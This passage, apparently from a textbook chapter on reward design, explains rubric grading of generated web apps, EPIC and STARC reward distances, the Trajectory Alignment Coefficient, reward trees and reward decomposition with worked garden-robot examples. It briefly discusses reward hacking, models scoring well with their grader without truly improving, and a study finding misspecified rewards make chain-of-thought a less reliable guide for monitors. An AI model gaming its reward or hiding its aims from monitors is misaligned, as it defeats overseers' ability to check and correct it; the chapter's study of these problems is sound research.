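On low-scoring policies, the vision-language judge, Claude Opus 5, came about as close to the benchmark as the human raters did. On high-scoring policies, its average error was about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.23 for the human raters. The hopping controller shows that the benchmark is a doubtful standard for humanoids, but the human raters were measured against the same benchmark and came closer to it. If the judge is worst at comparing good policies, a search that relies on it will have trouble choosing among its best candidates.

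The researchers also had to correct the judging process. Some camera angles hid the result of the task, but the judge scored those clips anyway, and some task descriptions were wrong. People noticed both problems by watching the clips. An automated search would have kept optimizing its policies for the faulty scores. Giving the judge measurements such as speed and contact force would help with failures that someone has anticipated.

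### Grading written requests with rubrics

Developers also train language models on work that has no built-in measure of success, such as a web page a user requested. One approach is to write a *rubric*, a list of requirements derived from the request, and have a language model grade the work against it. The simplest rubric is a checklist of yes-or-no questions. It resembles the pass-fail tests described earlier, except that the grader must interpret each item instead of running a fixed program.

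In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to train a model that builds interactive web applications. People who know the domain wrote the rubrics with help from a language model. Each item is something a user could check, either when the page loads or after an action. For a page where residents book parcel deliveries, the items might be "shows today's free slots" and "clicking a slot reserves it". Any design that meets these items is acceptable.

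The grader reads the application's code and works out how it would behave. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the format or the code is invalid} \\ 0.1 & \text{if the application fails when it runs} \\ 0.2 + 0.8\,(1 - P) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $P$ is the sum of the penalties for unmet items, capped just below 1. Suppose failing to reserve a slot has a penalty of 0.5 and failing to show the free slots has a penalty of 0.1. A page with both faults has $P$ = 0.6 and earns 0.52. A page that reserves slots correctly but fails five minor items at 0.1 each earns 0.6, exactly as much as one whose only fault is that nobody can book anything. A rubric makes requirements easier to check, but its author still has to decide how they trade off.

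The grader also identifies the code that probably caused each fault. Training compares several attempts at the same request. If an attempt scores below their average, its faulty code counts three times as much as the rest, and related code counts one and a half times as much. If an attempt scores above the average, its faulty code gets no extra weight, because emphasising it would teach the model to repeat the fault.

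After reinforcement learning, the model passed 41.25% of the tests on MiniAppBench, a benchmark for such applications, up 14.4 percentage points. Its score on another benchmark, ArtifactsBench, rose by 4.5 points to 76.2. These gains on separate tests are some evidence that the model learned to build better applications and not just to get higher scores from its grader. They reflect the whole system, including the extra weight on faulty code, so they don't measure what rubrics alone contribute.

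A user's request leaves a lot unsaid, and the rubric's author has to fill the gaps. If residents also expect a reminder on the morning of the delivery, but neither the request nor the rubric mentions one, a page without reminders can earn full marks. The grader may score every item with high confidence, and only the user, who takes no part in the training, knows that something is missing.

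## Inspecting a reward function and the behaviour it produces

A designer who gets a reward function from a reward model, a language model or a colleague will want to know what behaviour it rewards before training an agent on it. Reading the code is the obvious start, but the code gives the reward for single steps, while the agent maximises the total over a run. For example, the two shaped versions of the garden reward described earlier look nearly the same in code. Both give +2 for a step towards the door, but a step away gives −4 in the first and −1 in the second. The first ranks policies as the original reward does, while under the second the robot can keep gaining reward by stepping forwards and back for ever. The resulting behaviour also depends on the environment. Neither version includes flowers, and the designer can't tell from the code whether the robot will meet any.

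### Comparing one reward with another

Designers often have two rewards for the same task, such as a fixed statement of the goal and a version tuned for training. Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced the *EPIC distance* (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). It measures how much two rewards differ and doesn't require training an agent on either.

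EPIC begins by converting each reward to a standard form that contains no shaping. In the notation of *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024), which uses the distance to keep learned rewards apart, the standard form of a reward $r$ is

$$C(r)(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma\, r(s',A,S') - r(s,A,S') - \gamma\, r(S,A,S')\right]$$

where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are two states and an action drawn independently at random. With no discount, this adds the average reward for moves that begin where this one ends, then subtracts the average for moves that begin where this one begins and the average for all moves. Any potential cancels out. EPIC then measures the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a sample of moves, and the distance is

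$$d = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for a perfect positive correlation and 1 for a perfect negative one. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it does not change the distance.

Suppose the garden has only three places, the path, the bed and the door, and a sampled move is equally likely to start or end at any of them. The original reward gives 19 for entering the door and −1 for entering the path or the bed. A colleague's version adds 20 for stepping onto the bed and subtracts 20 for stepping off it. This change is potential-based shaping, with a potential of 20 on the bed and 0 elsewhere, although it looks like it encourages trampling the flowers. Another version has no shaping but includes a penalty of 30 for entering the bed.

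| Version compared with the original | Correlation of the raw rewards | Correlation of the standard forms | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| +20 onto the bed, −20 off it | 0.35 | 1 | 0 |
| Penalty of 30 for entering the bed | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.31 |

Under the colleague's version, stepping from the path to the bed earns 19. Moves that start on the bed average −7.67, moves that start on the path average 12.33, and all moves average 5.67. The standard form of the step is therefore 19 − 7.67 − 12.33 − 5.67 = −6.67. The step has the same standard form under the original reward, where it is −1 − 5.67 = −6.67. Using the raw correlations, the designer would have rejected the harmless version and accepted the one that changes the robot's route.

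The original needed one subtraction because it depends only on the place the robot enters. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this shortcut to compare a simple yes-or-no measure of success with rewards from CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

The distance depends on which moves the designer samples. If only 1% of sampled moves end on the bed and a third still end at the door, the distance for the penalty of 30 falls from 0.31 to 0.15, although the two rewards still favour opposite routes. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how badly the best policy for one reward can do under the other, but the limit is loose if that policy often makes moves that are rare in the sample.

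Because EPIC draws the two states independently, it also needs rewards for moves that can't happen, such as a jump from the gate to the door. Unlike a hand-written formula, a learned reward model may not return a sensible number for such a jump, because it wasn't trained on any. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) makes this objection and proposes a distance that uses a model of the environment to stay closer to moves that could occur.

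*STARC* (2023) addresses a different weakness of EPIC, which can separate rewards that rank all policies identically. It describes EPIC as three steps (remove the shaping, scale both rewards to the same size, measure the distance between them) and makes the first step remove more. On the path with a 10% chance of slipping into the bed, a penalty of 30 for each slip and a penalty of 3 for each use of the path are equal on average, so they rank all policies identically. The EPIC distance between them is still above zero because the rewards for individual moves differ, while the STARC distance is zero. A small STARC distance also guarantees that no policy can look better under one reward and be much worse under the other, and a large one guarantees that such a policy exists. But if rain might make slips more common, a designer would want to know that the two penalties differ, because they would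 no longer be equal on average.

Gleave and colleagues found that a learned reward's distance from the true one predicted how well agents trained on it would do, even in new environments. In the BIRD benchmark, however, distance from the reference reward barely predicted how well agents did, probably because the BIRD rewards had to help a particular learner as well as define the task. Measuring any of these distances also requires a trusted reward to compare with, which the garden's owner doesn't have.

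### Comparing a reward with a person's rankings

The owner can still say which of several deliveries went better. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn such rankings into a score for a reward, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. For every pair of runs that the person has ranked, software checks which one has the higher return. The coefficient is

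$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, $Q$ the number on which they disagree, $X_0$ the number that only the reward ties, and $Y_0$ the number that only the person ties. Complete agreement gives 1 and complete disagreement gives −1.

Suppose the owner prefers the long route to a short route that tramples the flowers, and prefers either to no delivery. The coefficient then depends on the trampling penalty as follows:

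| Penalty | How the reward ranks the three | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Short, long, none | (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33 |
| 6 | Short and long tied, none | 2/√(3 × 2) = 0.82 |
| 7 to 15 | Long, short, none | 1 |
| 20 | Long, none, short | 0.33 |

The designer can see that a penalty of 0 is too low and 20 is too high without asking what the flowers are worth. But penalties of 7 and 15 both score 1, because rankings of single runs can't distinguish them. The owner would have to rank gambles too, as with learning from error-free comparisons, and Muslimani and colleagues define the coefficient to allow for this. In Knox's driving example, the reward function's ranking differs from the person's only on whether driving with a 10% chance of a crash is better than staying parked. That is one pair out of six, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

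Potential-based shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged, but only if the runs in each pair start from the same place or the same mix of places. Under the original reward, a run that starts one step from the door returns 19, and the short route from the gate returns 16. A potential of −3 times the distance to the door adds 3 to the run from the doorstep and 12 to the run from the gate. The totals become 22 and 28, so the run from the gate now has the higher return.

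The choice of runs matters more than their number. In the food-and-water grid, coefficients based on 12 varied runs correlated highly with those based on 1,200. Muslimani and colleagues obtained this variety by partially training agents on different rewards. If all of the owner's sample deliveries come from a paved courtyard, for example, a reward that ignores flowers can still score 1.

### Whether the coefficient changes what designers choose

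Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient by asking 11 practitioners to choose between two rewards for the food-and-water grid. All of them could see an expert's ranking of 12 runs, with videos. With only the rewards and the ranking, they picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time, and six of the 11 did no better than chance. One wrote that it is "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". They were right 93% of the time when they also had the coefficient, and 95% when they had both the coefficient and a plot of the two rankings. On a seven-point scale, their ratings of how demanding the task was fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the coefficient alone.

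The task suited the coefficient well because the "expert" ranking and the judgement of which choice was right both came from the task's own measure of success. A participant could do well by picking the reward with the higher coefficient, without understanding either reward. Three participants also made every choice correctly without the coefficient. Muslimani and colleagues themselves warn that the coefficient would be misleading if the rankings misrepresented what a person believes.

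Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave 11 practitioners the harder job of setting all eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander, a game in which a craft must land between two flags. One of the researchers had watched 148 pairs of clips and chosen the better landing in each. Five participants could see the return their current weights gave each clip. The other six could also see the coefficient.

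Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when the designer had seen the coefficient and in 20% when the designer hadn't. The evidence is weaker than those averages suggest, because the reported spread for the five people without the coefficient is possible only if one person's weights worked almost every time and the other four people's almost never did. The game's standard reward succeeded every time, so the coefficient didn't make tuning reliable. It also didn't save much work, since participants changed their weights about 44 times with it and 50 times without.

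Still, participants without the coefficient could have worked out roughly the same thing by counting the pairs that their weights got right. Putting the count into one number apparently helped people use information they already had. These small studies are also rare in measuring designers' decisions, whereas the case for EPIC and STARC rests on proofs and on experiments with agents. Other researchers have begun to use the coefficient as a standard measure. For example, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used it to score rewards learned from invented outcomes.

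### Growing a reward that people can read

A low coefficient shows that a reward function matches someone's rankings poorly, but not which part of the function is responsible. If the function is a neural network, the designer can't find that part by reading the network. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, replace the network with a *reward tree*, which works like a flow chart. A series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the robot on the bed?", leads each step of a run to a *leaf*, which holds the reward for that step.

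Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, refine the method. Their software grows a tree from people's comparisons of runs in four stages:

1. It gives each run a score, so that runs people preferred tend to score higher.
2. It spreads each run's score evenly over its steps. The reward for a leaf is the average over all the steps that land in it.
3. It tries every available question at every leaf, adds the one that leaves the fewest comparisons wrongly predicted, and repeats until no question helps.
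4. It removes questions that contribute little, with a small charge for each leaf to keep the tree short.

Suppose the owner prefers a clip of ten steps without trampling to one in which the robot spends two of its ten steps on the bed. The software scores the first clip 0 and the second −20, which is 0 and −2 per step. A tree with a single leaf gives every step the average, −1, so both clips total −10 and the tree fails to predict the owner's choice. After a split on "is the robot on the bed?", the two steps on the bed get −2 each. The other 18 steps get their average, −16/18, or about −0.89 each. The clean clip now totals −8.9 and the other −11.1, which matches the owner's choice, so the software keeps the split.

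The example also shows a weakness, since eight steps on ordinary ground received part of the penalty for the trampling because they were in the same clip. More comparisons would correct most of this, but a leaf that few steps reach can still end up with the wrong reward.

### Trees for flying jets

In *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) explain that aviation might need readable rewards because pilots recognise good handling but can't always explain it, and engineers want to check any rule that affects safety. They used three tasks in a simple flight simulator: joining another jet in formation, chasing a jet that turns erratically, and approaching a runway. Each reward model learned from 1,000 comparisons between 200 runs. A hidden formula made the comparisons in place of a pilot.

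The table gives the median loss over ten repeats. A loss of 0 means the agent flew as well as one given the hidden formula, and 1 means it flew no better than at random.

| Task | Neural network | Reward tree | Tree with the original splitting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formation | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Landing | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

The trees performed slightly worse on every task. Scarce or faulty data affected trees and networks about equally, and performance fell noticeably only when more than about 20% of the comparisons were wrong. On two tasks, the trees predicted the comparisons better than the networks did but trained slightly worse agents, so accuracy on comparisons isn't a complete test of a reward.

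Bewley and colleagues could read their best tree for the chase task, which had 17 leaves, to see what it had learned. It had learned the altitude, 50, below which the hidden formula imposed a heavy penalty, and agents trained on it went below that altitude in only 8 of 500 runs. It had not learned the ideal distance from the other jet, which was 20; its smallest distance threshold was 43.3. One leaf gave a high reward for being far from the other jet, based on a single step from an otherwise excellent run.

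The researchers could also trace a leaf back to the comparisons behind it. The low-altitude leaf contained 30 steps from four runs. In 49 comparisons between a run that had entered this leaf and one that had entered its neighbour, the run that had flown too low lost every time. A designer who disagreed with the leaf would know which judgements to review.

No pilot made any of these comparisons, and the researchers read the trees themselves, already knowing the hidden formula. We don't yet know whether an engineer without that knowledge would notice the missing distance. A tree can also use only the features that someone has listed. Engineers chose 30 for the jets. If a list for the garden left out flowers, the tree would still be readable but wouldn't include them.

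### Breaking a score into parts

*Reward decomposition* keeps the parts of a reward separate so that a designer can see why an agent chose one action over another. In a version that Zoe Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed in 2019, the agent learns a separate estimate of future reward for each part and acts on the total. If *c* = 8, the robot at the gate compares:

| Route | Delivery | Time | Flowers | Total |
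|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20 | −4 | −8 | 8 |
| Long | 20 | −10 | 0 | 10 |

The robot goes round because the flowers outweigh the extra time by 8 to 6. The owner can also see from these numbers that a slightly longer detour would reverse the decision. But the explanation depends on the agent's estimates, which may be wrong, and on whether the reward was divided into useful parts.

Developers have tried something similar with the reward models used to train language models. These networks score passages of text and have too many parameters for a person to read. In 2024, Haoxiang Wang and colleagues built one that rates an answer on named qualities, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and then weights the ratings according to the request. A developer can see whether an answer scored well because it was correct or because it was long, provided that the "correctness" rating really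 measures correctness.

Other researchers test a finished reward model from the outside. In 2025, Brian Christian and colleagues had ten openly available reward models score every possible one-token answer (a token is a word or part of a word) to questions about values. Models built for similar purposes gave substantially different scores, and rewording a question could change which answers a model scored highest. This test can reveal a strange preference that nobody thought to look for, but one-token answers are very different from the text these models normally score.

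### Telling a bad reward from bad training

When an agent misbehaves, the reward may favour the behaviour, or the agent may have failed to learn what the reward favours. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026), a teaching tool, shows how similar the two can look. An agent on a 5×5 grid starts in one corner and has to reach a goal eight steps away. Reaching the goal gives +10, and each step before that gives −0.1. Falling into one of two pits normally gives −10 and ends the run. The nearest pit is four steps from the start, and the discount factor is 0.95.

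Students can change the reward for the pit and watch what happens:

| Reward for the pit | Return for going to the goal | Return for going to the pit | Best policy | What the trained agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 6.38 | 4.00 | Go to the goal | Goes to the pit, 10 times out of 10 |
| +20 | 6.38 | 16.86 | Go to the pit | Goes to the pit, 10 times out of 10 |

The pit is the better destination only when its reward is above 7.774. At +20, the agent has learned exactly what the reward function favours, so the designer has to change the reward. At +5, the agent still goes to the pit, even though reaching the goal would earn more. The pit is closer and ends the run, so the agent rarely gets far enough to discover the goal. Jueng admits to first mistaking this for reward hacking.

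Jueng classifies the +5 case as a failure of exploration and not of the reward, but both contribute. The same learning method finds the goal when the pit's reward is −10. Raising that reward to +5 leaves the best policy unchanged but changes the ranking of the poorer ones. Falling into the pit becomes better than wandering for ever, which returns −2. An agent that is still learning spends most of its time comparing poor policies, so a reward that ranks them badly can mislead it even if it ranks the best policy first. More exploration would help, and so would correcting the pit's reward.

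The tool finds the best policy by calculating the value of every square, which is impossible for most real tasks. A designer can often get the same diagnosis by scoring two runs under the written reward, one with the bad behaviour and one with behaviour the designer would accept. If the garden robot tramples the flowers, its run scores 16 and the long route scores 10, so the problem is in the reward. If the robot never leaves the gate, it scores no more than 0, which is less than the long route, so the problem is in training. One of the checks for driving rewards works the same way, by comparing a crash with a parked car. But the designer needs an acceptable run, which is hard to produce when nobody yet knows how to do the task.

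### A clear reward and a surprising agent

Even a reward with a few weights can lead to unexpected behaviour. Muslimani, Du and colleagues also trained reward models to maximise a smoothed version of their coefficient, and used them to teach driving styles in *Gran Turismo*. From comparisons that favoured aggressive driving, the reward model learned a weight of 2.7 for overtaking and a collision penalty close to zero, whereas the game's default reward sets both at 0.5.

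Anyone reading those weights would expect much more overtaking. The trained agents hit other cars and left the track more often than agents trained on the default reward, but they didn't attempt significantly more overtakes or finish in better positions. The researchers suggest that spinning and running onto slippery ground cancelled out any gains. For a timid style, the software learned a reward function with no reward for overtaking and a collision penalty of 2.4. Agents trained on it behaved as a reader would predict, with fewer overtaking attempts, fewer collisions and worse finishing positions.

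Understanding a reward lets a designer control what training encourages, but does not give full control over the agent. The agent may have learned an aim that matched the reward during training but differs from it in other situations, and inspecting the reward cannot reveal this. A designer might hope to learn a language model's aim from its written reasoning, but Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found that training on misspecified rewards makes this reasoning a less reliable guide.

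### Recording why the reward is as it is

Since some faults will appear only after release, whoever revises a reward needs to know why the designer chose it. Gilbert and colleagues propose that developers keep a *Reward Report* for each system. It records which kinds of feedback the system takes into account, which performance measures the designers considered, and why they thought the chosen states, actions and rewards were appropriate. It also states when developers must update the report, for example after evaluating how the system performs in use. Reward Reports extend *model cards* and *datasheets*, which document machine learning models and datasets, but are meant to change throughout the system's life.

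Gilbert and colleagues want regulators, standards bodies and civil society groups to read these reports, so that outsiders can audit a design choice or challenge it in court. Their proposal is a policy argument and doesn't test whether keeping such a report leads designers to choose differently. A report can also record only the choices that designers noticed they were making, so a designer who never thought about flowers won't write down a reason for ignoring them.

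They would, however, write down where they tested the robot. The reward function doesn't contain that information, and both an engineer and inverse reward design need it to interpret a missing trampling penalty.
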